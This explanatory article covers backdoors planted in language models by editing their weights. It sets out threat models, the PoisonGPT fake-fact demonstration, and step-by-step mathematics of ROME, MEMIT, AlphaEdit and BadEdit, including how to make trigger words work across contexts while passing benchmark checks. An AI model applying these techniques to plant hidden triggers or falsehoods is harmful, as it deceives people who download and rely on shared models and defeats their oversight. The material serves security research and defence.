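# Backdoors installed in large language models by editing their weights

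## What a backdoor is and who could edit one into a model

A backdoor in a language model is a hidden rule that makes the model produce output an attacker chose when its input contains a trigger. Otherwise, the model behaves normally. The trigger can be a word, a phrase, a topic or some feature of the context. Most research on backdoors concerns models that learned the rule from tampered training data. Researchers have also shown that an attacker can write the rule directly into a trained model by changing a small fraction of its numerical weights. This technique, called model editing, began as a way to correct outdated facts without retraining the model.

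In a harmless example of a backdoor, someone tampers with a language model that sorts film reviews into positive and negative, so that one rare, meaningless word makes it answer "negative". The model then labels a glowing review negative if it contains the word, but still labels the same review positive without it, along with every other glowing review a tester is likely to try. *BadEdit* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested backdoors on a task of this kind. A rare word suits the attacker because ordinary users almost never type it, so they are unlikely to set off the backdoor by accident.

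The usual measure of such an attack is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted, as judged by a stated scorer. Here the scorer only has to check for the word "negative". An ASR should be reported with the untriggered rate (the same share, measured on inputs without the trigger) and the unedited model's rate for comparison. If half of the test reviews are negative, for example, an unedited model answers "negative" on about half of them, so an ASR of 55% would be little evidence of a backdoor. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) also tested near-miss triggers, which resemble the real trigger but should not activate the backdoor.

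An attacker changes the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model turns input into output. A checkpoint is a saved file of those weights that people can download or deploy. Developers of open-weight models publish the checkpoint, so anyone can run it, alter it and share the altered copy. Developers of closed models keep it private and sell access through an API, an interface that takes prompts and returns answers.

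Before release, most developers also put a model through safety training, which teaches it to refuse harmful requests. A backdoor can switch those refusals off. Scoring this kind of backdoor is much harder, since someone has to judge whether a whole answer really complies with the request.

### The parts of a transformer that matter here

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, typically a list of thousands of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of blocks, each with two parts. The attention part moves information between positions, so the vector for "bank" can pick up information from "river" a few words earlier. The MLP layer, or feed-forward part, takes the vector at each position separately and returns another.

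Neither part replaces the vector it receives. Each adds to it. Leaving out some rescaling, a typical block computes

$$h' = h + \text{Attention}(h), \qquad h'' = h' + \text{MLP}(h')$$

where $h$ is the running vector at one position and the attention part also reads the vectors at earlier positions. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. After the last block, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token.

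Small edits are feasible because each layer adds its output to a running vector. An attacker can alter one MLP layer and leave the rest of the network unchanged. If the altered layer adds something new to the vector when the trigger is present, the later layers will carry it through to the output. When the trigger is absent, the layer must add roughly what it did before the edit, which is the difficult part.

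### Poisoning the data or writing to the weights

The older way to install a backdoor is through the training data. The attacker writes documents in which the trigger and the desired behaviour occur together and gets them into the training set. The model then learns to link the two when the developer trains it.

Planting a backdoor through training data takes less text than researchers used to assume. They thought an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would be an enormous amount for a large model. Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (individual weights), and planted a backdoor that made them produce gibberish after a trigger. About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, but 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the training data.

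Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, extended the method to models that run commands on a computer. They poisoned only the first stage of training. With 0.1% of that data poisoned, their largest model (4 billion parameters) ran the attacker's command on 92.7% of triggered prompts. This figure somewhat overstates the attack's reliability, because it counts a prompt as a success if any one of 32 attempts worked. The trigger in that test occurs naturally in file paths; when the trigger was a rare string planted in the input, the rate was 10.5%. Poisoning 0.1% of their corpus took about 100 million tokens, far more than Souly and colleagues needed to make models produce gibberish, but the attack still worked some of the time at 0.0005%, or roughly 500,000 tokens.

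A data poisoner needs no access to the model and pays for none of the training, but gives up control. The attacker in Hu and colleagues' set-up does not know the model's architecture, data mixture or chat format, and cannot check the result before release. The backdoor also has to survive any later training. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean data gradually weakened a backdoor that made a model switch languages.

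An attacker who edits the weights needs the checkpoint, but can then build the backdoor, test it, and start again from a clean copy if it fails.

Someone who holds the checkpoint could also fine-tune it, meaning train it a little further, on poisoned examples, so access alone does not explain why anyone would edit it instead. Li and colleagues compared the two methods on GPT2-XL, an older and fairly small model. Fine-tuning on 67,349 examples took 2.2 hours and reached an attack success rate of 99%, but the model's score on an unrelated question-answering test fell by 29%. With only 15 examples, fine-tuning reached 74% and did nearly as much damage. Their editing method used 15 examples, took about two minutes and came close to 100%, with small side effects. The time saved seems to matter least, since 2.2 hours of computing is unlikely to deter an attacker. Needing less data and doing less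 damage matter more, because a model that has visibly got worse at other tasks is hard to pass off as a good one.

### Who can make the edit

The attacker in most of this research is a redistributor, who downloads a clean open-weight model, edits it, and uploads the result under a new name, perhaps claiming it is better at some task. Other people then download it and use it, and the attacker controls nothing after that point. Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *Lazare, veni foras*, assume that the attacker cannot control the victim's instructions to the model or the machine it runs on. They also note that people often run a checkpoint other than the original release. It may be a compressed copy, a fine-tuned version or a merge of several models, downloaded from a public site, so users commonly come across checkpoints that strangers have altered.

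Someone has to supply the trigger to activate the backdoor. *Position* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a bank that uses a language model to decide on loans. An applicant who knows the trigger writes it into the application, and the attacker never accesses the bank's computers. When the trigger is something like a topic or the name of an organisation, the victim supplies it during normal work.

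The other possible attacker is an insider, an employee of the developer who can change the weights before deployment. An insider could backdoor even a closed model, whose users never handle the weights. Read access would not be enough, because a thief who copied the weights could edit only the copy, and the developer's customers would go on using the original.

Someone with only API access cannot edit a model's weights. The US standards agency NIST (2025) lists "query access" (sending prompts and reading answers) and "model control" (changing the parameters) as separate capabilities in its classification of attacks on AI. Query access allows prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read, but this does not change the weights.

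A customer of a public fine-tuning API can backdoor a model but cannot pick a weight matrix and overwrite it. NIST counts these APIs as a form of model control, and Souly and colleagues used one to backdoor OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo. However, the customer chooses only the training examples, and the provider's software computes the change to the weights, so this is data poisoning with a small dataset.

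### The case that editing is a serious risk

Youssef and colleagues give general reasons to worry that people will edit backdoors into models. Public code libraries let people with little programming skill apply the main editing methods. The edits are quick, and one method changes ten facts in a 7-billion-parameter model in under three minutes. They are also precise and leave most other behaviour unchanged. ROME, a method that changes a single matrix in one MLP layer, produced the new fact 99.8% of the time on GPT2-XL, and 88.1% of the time when the question was reworded. The sites where people share models do not verify that an uploaded checkpoint came from the training its description claims.

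Most of these figures are for editing facts, which is easier than installing a trigger because a fact has a fixed subject, while a trigger word has to work in any sentence. The figures show that editing can change facts accurately with few resources, but they don't show how well it installs backdoors.

Youssef and colleagues also answer several objections, including that editing damages models. Some single ROME edits have made a model incoherent, and long series of edits make models forget. They reply that later versions of the methods fixed much of this. Even without those fixes, an attacker installing a backdoor may need only one successful edit and can discard any broken copies.

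Another objection is that most people use closed models such as ChatGPT, which outsiders cannot edit. Youssef and colleagues answer that journalists and privacy-conscious organisations often prefer models they can run themselves, and that insiders could edit closed models. Both points are right, but the reach of someone who redistributes an edited model still depends on how many people download models from strangers.

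Editing seems to add a risk beyond the bias and falsehoods that unedited models already produce, because its effects may be harder to detect. Many methods for finding bias or misinformation rely on systematic patterns, and an edit that affects one narrow case may not produce any.

### The Mithril Security demonstration

In the best-known public demonstration, from July 2023, Daniel Huynh and Jade Hardouin of the company Mithril Security used ROME to change one fact in GPT-J-6B, an open model with 6 billion parameters from the research group EleutherAI. *PoisonGPT*, their account of the work, reports that the edited model named Yuri Gagarin as the first person on the moon and answered other questions as before. They uploaded it to Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, under the name "EleuterAI", one letter short of the real group's. According to a press report in the AI Incident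 Database, the page warned that this was not the real EleutherAI and that the model was for research only, but it did not mention the planted falsehood.

Huynh and Hardouin report one benchmark result for the edited model, a 0.1% difference in accuracy from the original on ToxiGen, a test about toxic language. This is limited evidence for the claim, often repeated in later accounts, that the model still performed normally on benchmarks. ToxiGen would not be expected to detect a changed fact about the moon landing. The result does support their narrower point that a site screening uploads with general benchmarks would have let this model through.

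The demonstration had no separate trigger word because ROME does not need one to change a fact. The method ties a new answer to a subject, in this case the first man on the moon, and the model gives that answer when a question brings up the subject, so the subject acts as the trigger. This suits someone who wants to spread a falsehood, since every user who asks will get it without further action by the attacker. It also makes the edit easy to find for anyone who thinks to ask that question. Testers are very unlikely to guess a secret trigger word, but somebody has to get that word into the input.

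Hugging Face disabled the repository after Mithril Security announced what it had done. No scan or user complaint exposed the model.

### Has anyone found one in real use?

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of an edited backdoor found in real use. The security company AISLE writes in *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* that this sort of tampering "has already happened in the wild", but its example is the Mithril Security demonstration.

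A model consists of weights plus the code that runs them. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes tampering with the weights from tampering with the code, which is ordinary malware. The malicious models found in circulation so far involve tampering with the code. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face in November 2026 and found five malicious models, which had been downloaded 2,428 times in total. Their makers had tampered with the chat template, a small program that formats each conversation before the model reads it. In one campaign, they had also hidden a Windows program at the end of the model file. Some of the templates responded to a trigger phrase by adding an instruction that the user never saw. To a user, this looks like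 a backdoor in the model, but it comes from the template rather than the weights.

Düzgün's scan could not detect edited weights, because the tool inspects templates and stray data and does not compare a model's weights with those of the original. The lack of a known case is weak evidence that none exists, since a model with a working backdoor passes ordinary tests. It may, however, reflect what attackers find convenient. Both groups that Düzgün identified used the template, which takes no knowledge of a model's internals.

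## How a small weight change stores a new association

An MLP layer handles each vector in two steps. It first multiplies the vector by an input matrix and passes the result through a simple function that suppresses negative numbers. This gives a longer vector, typically four times the length of the original. The layer then multiplies the longer vector by its output matrix $W$ and adds the result to the residual stream. Model-editing researchers call the vector that enters $W$ the key, $k$, and the vector that $W$ returns the value, $v$. Leaving out some rescaling again,

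$$v = Wk, \qquad k = \sigma(W_{\text{in}}h')$$

where $W_{\text{in}}$ is the input matrix and $\sigma$ is the suppressing function. (The attention part has its own "keys" and "values", which are unrelated.) ROME and its successors leave $W_{\text{in}}$ alone and change only $W$.

The names come from Teuvo Kohonen and James Anderson's 1972 idea that a matrix can work as a memory. If the keys $k_1$ and $k_2$ have length one and are at right angles to each other, the matrix $W = v_1k_1^\top + v_2k_2^\top$ associates $k_1$ with $v_1$ and $k_2$ with $v_2$. Multiplying $W$ by $k_1$ gives $v_1$, because $k_1^\top k_1 = 1$ and $k_2^\top k_1 = 0$, and multiplying it by $k_2$ gives $v_2$ for the same reason. Each term is a column vector times a row vector, and adding another such term (a rank-one update) stores another association. In a real model the keys overlap, so a new association also changes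 the outputs for other keys. ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit differ mainly in how they limit those changes.

### Does an MLP layer really work as a memory?

In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) examined individual neurons in a 16-layer language model. A neuron here is one entry of $k$. It multiplies one column of $W$, so when active it adds a multiple of that column to the layer's output. For each of 160 randomly chosen neurons, they collected the 25 pieces of training text that activated it most and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron, such as text about television shows or phrases ending in a particular word.

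The link between those patterns and the output was weaker. In the upper layers, the word a neuron's column most favoured matched the word that came next in its strongest example in about 3.5% of cases, far above chance. In the lower ten layers, the rate was close to zero. A typical input also activated hundreds of neurons per layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every individual neuron. These results suggest a layer's output usually comes from many neurons acting together, which is one reason to treat the whole vector $k$ as the key, as ROME does.

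The patterns were also mostly about wording and topic. The claim that MLP layers store facts came later, as *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) recounts. Some of the best-known evidence for it comes from Meng, Bau and colleagues, whose *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) introduced ROME. They gave GPT2-XL 1,000 factual prompts that it completed correctly, then added random noise to the subject's name, which cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. They then restored the original output of some components and measured how much of the lost probability returned, a procedure they call causal tracing. Restoring the MLP outputs at the last token of the subject's name, over ten neighbouring layers, raised the probability by up to 6.6 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for the attention outputs at the same token.

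Meng and colleagues then used their editing method, ROME, to change facts in a middle MLP layer. Across 7,500 test edits on GPT2-XL, ROME made a false answer more probable than the true one essentially every time, and did so for 96.4% of reworded prompts. On prompts about similar subjects, the true answer remained more probable than the false one 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. The researchers took this as confirmation that the middle layers store the facts.

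Causal tracing is a poor guide to which layer to edit. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) took 652 facts that GPT-J knew and compared the causal tracing result at a layer with the success of a ROME edit at the same layer. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this only to 94.8%. Edits also worked at layers where tracing found little sign of the fact. On average, ROME achieved more than 96% of the possible increase in the new answer's probability at every layer they tried except the last. They got similar results for erasing a fact and for strengthening one.

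Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information from other layers, which is plausible because every layer adds to the same residual stream. They don't dismiss tracing, since it helped to show that the last token of the subject matters. Their tests covered simple facts in short English prompts and models of up to 6 billion parameters, so the result may not apply to larger models or other kinds of behaviour. However, Wang and Veitch (2025) reached a compatible conclusion in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, after finding that in one case the best possible edits at randomly chosen places in a model worked as well as adjusting the whole model. A successful edit is therefore little evidence that the edited place held the original behaviour.

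The key-value description also calls for caution because it applies to any linear layer trained by gradient descent, not just to MLP layers or to facts. Each training example adds an error vector times an input vector to the layer's matrix, so one can rewrite the layer as a key-value memory, as *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) points out. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) gives one way to construct MLP layers that store facts and work inside a transformer, but it still calls fact-storing MLPs poorly understood.

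An attacker does not need to know where the model stores facts. The edit works if the trigger produces a distinctive key at some layer and the later layers respond to the new value. Several layers may work equally well.

### Deriving the ROME update

ROME starts from a new pair: a key $k_*$ and the value $v_*$ that $W$ should return for it. To change a fact, Meng and colleagues run the model on short texts that end with the subject's name and average the keys at the last token. They find $v_*$ by gradient descent, adjusting the layer's output until the model gives the new answer, with a penalty for changing how it describes the subject in general. Neither step alters any weights. (A trigger word needs a different choice of pair.)

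The remaining problem is to find a new matrix $W'$ that returns $v_*$ for $k_*$ and otherwise behaves as much like $W$ as possible. Write $\Delta = W' - W$ for the change, and $r = v_* - Wk_*$ for the gap between the wanted output and the current one. Let the columns of $K_0$ be the keys that the model normally sees. The edit moves the output for each ordinary key $k_i$ by $\Delta k_i$, and the sum of the squared movements is

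$$\sum_i \|\Delta k_i\|^2 = \|\Delta K_0\|^2 = \operatorname{tr}(\Delta C \Delta^\top), \qquad C = K_0K_0^\top$$

The matrix $C$ summarises how heavily ordinary keys use each direction. The calculation depends on those keys only through $C$, so the editor doesn't need the individual keys. Meng and colleagues estimate $C$ from a sample of Wikipedia text.

ROME minimises this sum subject to $\Delta k_* = r$. The standard tool for a problem with an exact constraint is a Lagrange multiplier, here a vector $\mu$. Setting the derivative of $\tfrac12\operatorname{tr}(\Delta C\Delta^\top) - \mu^\top(\Delta k_* - r)$ with respect to $\Delta$ to zero gives

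$$\Delta C = \mu k_*^\top, \quad\text{so}\quad \Delta = \mu\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top$$

as long as $C$ has an inverse. Multiplying by $k_*$ and applying the constraint gives $r = \mu\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*$, which fixes $\mu$. Substituting it back gives the ROME update:

$$W' = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

Meng and colleagues assume that training left $W$ as the best least-squares fit to the old keys and values. Directly minimising the change gives the same formula without that assumption.

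The column vector $v_* - Wk_*$ is what the edit adds to the layer's output. The row vector $(C^{-1}k_*)^\top$ determines how much of it to add for a given key, and the denominator scales that amount to exactly 1 when the key is $k_*$. For any other key $x$, the output moves by

$$r\,\frac{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top x}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

The size of the change varies smoothly with $x$, so the edited matrix has no threshold that separates the intended key from similar ones. A key that scores half as high as the intended one gets half the change. Later layers are nonlinear, so they may still respond very differently to a half-sized change than to a full one.

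The factor $C^{-1}$ gives less weight to directions in which ordinary keys have large components. Without it, the row vector would be $k_*^\top$, and the edit would change the output for each ordinary key in proportion to that key's overlap with $k_*$.

### A worked example

Let $W$ be the 2×2 identity matrix, which returns every key unchanged, and let

$$C = \begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad k_* = \begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad v_* = \begin{pmatrix}1\\3\end{pmatrix}$$

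The 4 and the 1 mean that ordinary keys use the first direction more heavily than the second. The current output for $k_*$ is $(1, 1)$, so the gap $r$ is $(0, 2)$. Next, $C^{-1}k_* = (0.25, 1)$ and the denominator is $0.25 + 1 = 1.25$, which makes the scaled row vector $(0.2, 0.8)$. The added matrix is

$$\Delta = \begin{pmatrix}0\\2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.2&0.8\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0.4&1.6\end{pmatrix}$$

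As a check, $\Delta k_* = (0, 0.4 + 1.6) = (0, 2)$, so the new output is exactly $(1, 3)$.

The edit also changes the outputs for other keys that go through the same matrix. The output for the common key $(1, 0)$ moves by 0.4. If $C$ were the identity, the scaled row vector would be $(0.5, 0.5)$ and that output would move by 1. The output for the rare key $(0, 1)$ moves by 1.6 instead of 1. If we count the first direction four times and the second once, as $C$ does, the total squared disturbance is $4 \times 0.4^2 + 1.6^2 = 3.2$, compared with 5 for the identity.

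ROME therefore reduces the total damage by shifting side effects onto rarely used directions. This helps an attacker, because a test on ordinary text will mostly produce ordinary keys. But "rare" means rare in the sample used to compute $C$. If that sample was Wikipedia text and the victim uses the model for programming, the victim's inputs could often use some of the directions that absorb the side effects.

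The method also can do little to protect ordinary keys from the change if the new key resembles them. If $k_*$ had been $(1, 0)$, the scaled row vector would also have been $(1, 0)$, and the common key would have received the full change whatever $C$ contained.

### MEMIT: many associations at once

ROME inserts one association at a time and works badly when repeated many times. In *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) tried to insert 10,000 facts into GPT-J. After successive ROME edits, the model gave the intended answer for 21.0% of them, down from 26.4% before editing. With their new method, MEMIT, it did so for 96.7%.

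MEMIT computes one change for the whole batch. Let the columns of $K$ be the new keys, and the columns of $R$ the gaps between the wanted and current outputs. MEMIT drops the exact constraint and minimises the sum of two squared errors:

$$\|\Delta K_0\|^2 + \|\Delta K - R\|^2$$

The left term is the disturbance to ordinary keys, as in ROME, and the right term is the amount by which the new associations miss their targets. Setting the derivative to zero gives $\Delta C + (\Delta K - R)K^\top = 0$, and therefore

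$$\Delta = RK^\top(C + KK^\top)^{-1}$$

The product $RK^\top$ is a sum of rank-one updates, one for each association. The inverse corrects for overlap with ordinary keys (through $C$) and among the new keys (through $KK^\top$). *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) treats ROME and MEMIT as two versions of the same problem, with exact memorisation in ROME and least-squares memorisation in MEMIT.

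MEMIT meets its targets only approximately, partly because it uses least squares. With a single association, its update is the ROME update multiplied by $s/(1+s)$, where $s = k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*$. In the worked example $s$ is 1.25, so the output moves 1.25/2.25, or 56%, of the way to its target. Multiplying $C$ by a constant does not change the ROME update, because the constant cancels, but in MEMIT it changes the balance between preserving old associations and storing new ones. A larger $C$ preserves existing behaviour better but leaves the outputs for new associations further from their targets. New associations can also interfere with each other. If two keys are nearly the same but have very different targets, no small change to $W$ can meet both targets.

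MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers, because earlier work had found that smaller weight changes make edits more robust. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues choose a range of neighbouring layers (six in GPT-J) and calculate what the residual stream should contain after the last one. They then edit the layers in order, starting with the lowest. The first edit aims to close one sixth of the gap between the current residual stream and this target, the second aims to close one fifth of what remains, and so on until the last edit aims to close the rest. They run the model again after each edit, because changing one layer alters the keys in all the layers above it.

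Remeasuring the gap lets later layers correct some of the error left by earlier ones, but no layer remains to correct the last one. The method also relies on early changes reaching the end of the range intact, although the layers in between may alter them. *Rethinking Residual Distribution in Locate-then-Edit Model Editing* (2025) derives an upper bound on the resulting error in the weights, which grows with the distance from the final layer and the number of edits in the batch. An approximate value is often enough, as the 96.7% figure shows, because the new answer only has to become more probable than the alternatives.

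### AlphaEdit: avoiding the directions that ordinary keys use

ROME and MEMIT make changes in commonly used directions expensive but still allow them. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, set out to rule them out. They split the space of keys into perpendicular directions (the eigenvectors of $C$), each with a number showing how heavily ordinary keys use it (its eigenvalue). They discard the heavily used directions and build a matrix $P$, called a projector, that keeps only the part of a key lying in the rest. If ordinary keys have no component in the remaining directions, then $PK_0 = 0$. Any change of the form $\Delta P$ leaves the outputs for those keys exactly as they were, since

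$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0$$

The directions that ordinary keys never use make up what mathematicians call a null space. With the ordinary keys protected in this way, AlphaEdit can drop the term for them and minimise the error on the new associations, plus a penalty on the size of the change. The added matrix is then

$$RK^\top P\,(K_pK_p^\top P + KK^\top P + I)^{-1}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, which comes from the size penalty, and $K_p$ holds the keys from earlier edits, so that new edits do not overwrite them.

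In the worked example, only the second direction is treated as free, so $P$ turns $(1, 1)$ into $(0, 1)$. The table compares how far each method moves the three outputs, with MEMIT editing a single layer.

| Method | New key (target: 2) | Common key | Rare key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-one update with $C$ as the identity | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| ROME | 2 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| MEMIT | 1.11 | 0.22 | 0.89 |
| Projection without a size penalty | 2 | 0 | 2 |
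| AlphaEdit | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Projection protects the common key completely but harms the rare one. In this example the second direction is not really free, because $C$ has a 1 there rather than a 0. Real models have the same problem. Liu, Liu and Li (2026) point out in *BetaEdit* that ordinary keys usually make at least some use of every direction, so the exact null space contains only the zero vector. Fang and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero, and they treat small ones as zero. Their proof that edits leave preserved knowledge unchanged is sound for an exact null space, but their method uses an approximate one. Liu and colleagues found that the method's disturbance to ordinary keys in Llama-3-8B was above zero, grew over 2,000 edits and was often larger than MEMIT's.

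AlphaEdit nevertheless edits facts well. When Fang and colleagues used it to change 2,000 facts in Llama-3-8B, in batches of 100, the new answer became more probable than the old one in 98.9% of cases, compared with 65.7% for MEMIT. Suresh and Hariharan (2026) repeated the test in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* and got 99.3%.

At least for Llama-3-8B, the size penalty seems to explain most of AlphaEdit's advantage, and the projection may contribute little. In *FisherEdit*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that AlphaEdit's default projector for the instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B removed only a few dozen directions out of thousands. Switching it off made almost no difference to edit success or to neighbouring facts, while changing the strength of the size penalty made a large difference. When they made the projector remove more directions, neighbouring facts were better preserved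 but edit success fell sharply, because the removed directions also carried part of the new keys. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) describes the same trade-off and reports that projection weakens an edit most when its key overlaps with the directions that ordinary keys use.

All three methods also assume that the output of $W$ enters the residual stream largely unchanged. Gemma-2, a family of open models from Google, rescales each MLP layer's output before adding it. Suresh and Hariharan found that AlphaEdit made the new answer more probable in only 45% of cases on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma-2, compared with 99.8% on Qwen2.5-3B, and they suspect the rescaling is the cause. AlphaEdit also failed on Phi-3, but that result is weak evidence about editing because the unedited model could barely distinguish right answers from wrong ones in their set-up.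 An attacker may therefore have to adapt these formulas to the model's architecture.

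## From editing a fact to editing a trigger

ROME can tie a new answer to a person's name because the name refers to the same person in every question, but a trigger word has to work in any text. If an attacker wants a rare word to make the model label every film review containing it as negative, that word may follow praise for an actor in one review and a complaint about the plot in another. The same reviews without the word must still get their usual labels.

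Both requirements are hard to meet because the key at the trigger depends on the text before it. Attention in earlier blocks mixes information from the preceding words into the trigger's vector, so the edited MLP layer receives a different key in each review. Li and colleagues, who developed BadEdit, concluded that no single key could represent the trigger in all contexts. *Injecting Universal Jailbreak Backdoors into LLMs in Minutes* (2025), which describes a later editing attack, also notes that context affects the trigger's internal representation.

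### Why one key is not enough

A simplified calculation shows the problem. Suppose the key at the trigger is $t + c_i$, where $t$ comes from the trigger and $c_i$ comes from the text of review $i$. Suppose also that these vectors all have length one and are at right angles to each other, and that $C$ is the identity matrix. If ROME stores the single key $t + c_1$, the scaled row vector is $(t + c_1)/2$. The trigger in a new review produces the key $t + c_2$, which gets half of the intended change. But the first review without the trigger still contains $c_1$, which also gets half.

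Now suppose the attacker uses $n$ reviews and wants the same change for each. The smallest weight change that achieves this has the row vector

$$w = \frac{n\,t + c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_n}{n+1}$$

The trigger in a new review now gets $n/(n+1)$ of the change, while an old review without the trigger gets $1/(n+1)$. With 15 reviews, these shares are about 94% and 6%.

Adding more triggered reviews does not separate the trigger from other features the reviews share. Suppose each key is $t + g + d_i$, where $g$ is a part that all film reviews share and $d_i$ is particular to one review. The edit cannot distinguish $t$ from $g$, because the two always occur together in its examples. A new review without the trigger then gets $n/(2n+1)$ of the change, which is 48% with 15 reviews and approaches half as $n$ grows.

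The attacker can fix this by also using the same reviews without the trigger. If the edit must produce the full change for $t + g + d_i$ and no change for $g + d_i$, the smallest solution is $w = t$, which responds only to the trigger. Real keys do not separate this cleanly, and a realistic $C$ already penalizes edits along common directions. Still, the calculation shows why an attacker would want several triggered examples and matching clean ones.

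### BadEdit's three answers

BadEdit starts with 15 ordinary examples of the task the attacker wants to corrupt. The attacker copies each example, inserts the trigger at a random position in the copy, and replaces the correct answer with the one they want.

The method computes a separate key and value for each triggered example. It takes the key at the trigger's position. As in ROME, it averages the key over several surrounding texts and finds the value by gradient descent. The edited layer adds this value at the trigger's position, and attention in later blocks carries the effect to the end of the prompt, where the model gives its answer.

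BadEdit also makes a paired edit on the clean examples. For each layer it adds two updates, both in the MEMIT form:

$$\Delta = R_bK_b^\top(C + K_bK_b^\top)^{-1} + R_cK_c^\top(C + K_cK_c^\top)^{-1}$$

Here $b$ marks the keys and gaps for the backdoor, and $c$ marks those for the clean examples. This pairing is looser than the one in the simplified calculation. The clean examples have no trigger, so their keys come from a phrase in each example. The clean update also pushes the model towards the correct answer instead of just keeping its output unchanged, which can cause a bias. All the clean film reviews were positive, so Li and colleagues used only five to avoid overfitting the model to positive reviews.

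The third answer is to edit in small successive batches. Li and colleagues split the examples into five batches and recomputed the keys and values on the partly edited model each time. They argue that the examples conflict when the edit uses them all at once. Judging by the formula, batching may also let a clean update undo some of the damage from the previous batch's backdoor update. BadEdit calculates both updates in a batch from the same starting weights, so the clean update cannot correct damage from the backdoor update in its own batch, but the next batch starts from weights that include that damage.

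The number of batches mattered more for two common English words than for a short meaningless trigger. The meaningless trigger achieved an attack success rate (ASR) of 100% on film reviews with either two or five batches. For the common words, the ASR was 5.7% and 0% with two batches, but 87.3% and 92.3% with five. Li and colleagues suggest that a common word is hard to link to one output because it already has so many uses.

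### Results on GPT2-XL and GPT-J

Li and colleagues ran their main tests on GPT2-XL (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion). Both models were already old in 2024, so the results are mainly of historical interest. The edit changed the output matrices of three neighbouring MLP layers and took 120 seconds on GPT2-XL and 380 on GPT-J.

They tested four tasks, in which the trigger was meant to make the model label film reviews as negative, label news stories as sport, name one language as everyone's mother tongue, or give a negative opinion of whatever the user asked about. The table gives the ASR on prompts without worked examples.

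| Task | GPT2-XL, unedited | GPT2-XL, edited | GPT-J, unedited | GPT-J, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| News topics | 0.08% | 99.95% | 0% | 100% |
| Mother tongues | 0.09% | 99.84% | 0.04% | 99.97% |
| Opinions | 5.39% | 96.40% | 6.71% | 96.92% |

The unedited models almost never gave the attacker's answer on the first three tasks, so the edit clearly caused these results.

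Accuracy on clean inputs barely changed. On film reviews without worked examples, GPT2-XL scored 57.8% before and after the edit, but this is weak evidence because guessing between two labels would get about half right. Prompts with a few labelled examples give better evidence, because both models did the task well with them. GPT2-XL went from 86.12% to 86.08% and GPT-J from 92.66% to 92.55%. Li and colleagues did not report how often the edited models gave the attacker's chosen label without the trigger on these tasks, but a model that often called good reviews negative would have lost more accuracy than this. They also did not test strings that closely resemble the trigger.

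The backdoor depended partly on the exact wording of the answer. When the prompt used "bad" as the label instead of "negative", the ASR on film reviews fell to 61.5% on GPT2-XL and 58.3% on GPT-J. The method had fitted its values to the word "negative", which would explain the drop. The edit must also have captured some of the meaning, or the new label would have failed completely. Rewording the rest of the prompt had less effect. The ASR stayed above 90% in most cases, although it fell to 81.8% for news topics on GPT-J. An attacker who edits a classifier therefore benefits from knowing which labels the victim uses.

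The choice of layer mattered less. On GPT2-XL, edits in layers 15 to 35 achieved an ASR close to 100%, while edits in the first ten or last five layers were noticeably less effective. This fits Hase and colleagues' finding that many layers can be suitable for an edit whether or not they store the original behaviour.

Li and colleagues also tried the method on Falcon-7B and the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, and achieved ASRs between 91.6% and 100%. Larger models seemed to need more examples. With 5 to 11 examples, the ASR was considerably higher on the 1.5-billion-parameter model than on the 13-billion-parameter one, though 15 were enough for both.

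GPT2-XL and GPT-J had no safety training. The edit only had to change which answer they gave, and did not have to overcome a learned tendency to refuse. (Later studies used BadEdit as a baseline on safety-trained models, where the attacker has this further obstacle.)

### Is the comparison with fine-tuning fair?

BadEdit looks far better than fine-tuning when every method gets only 15 examples. In Li and colleagues' tests on news topics with GPT-J, BadEdit achieved an ASR of 100%. Fine-tuning on poisoned data achieved 0% when they trained the whole model, 9.9% when they trained only its first few layers, and 86.9% when they trained the whole model while keeping its outputs close to the original's.

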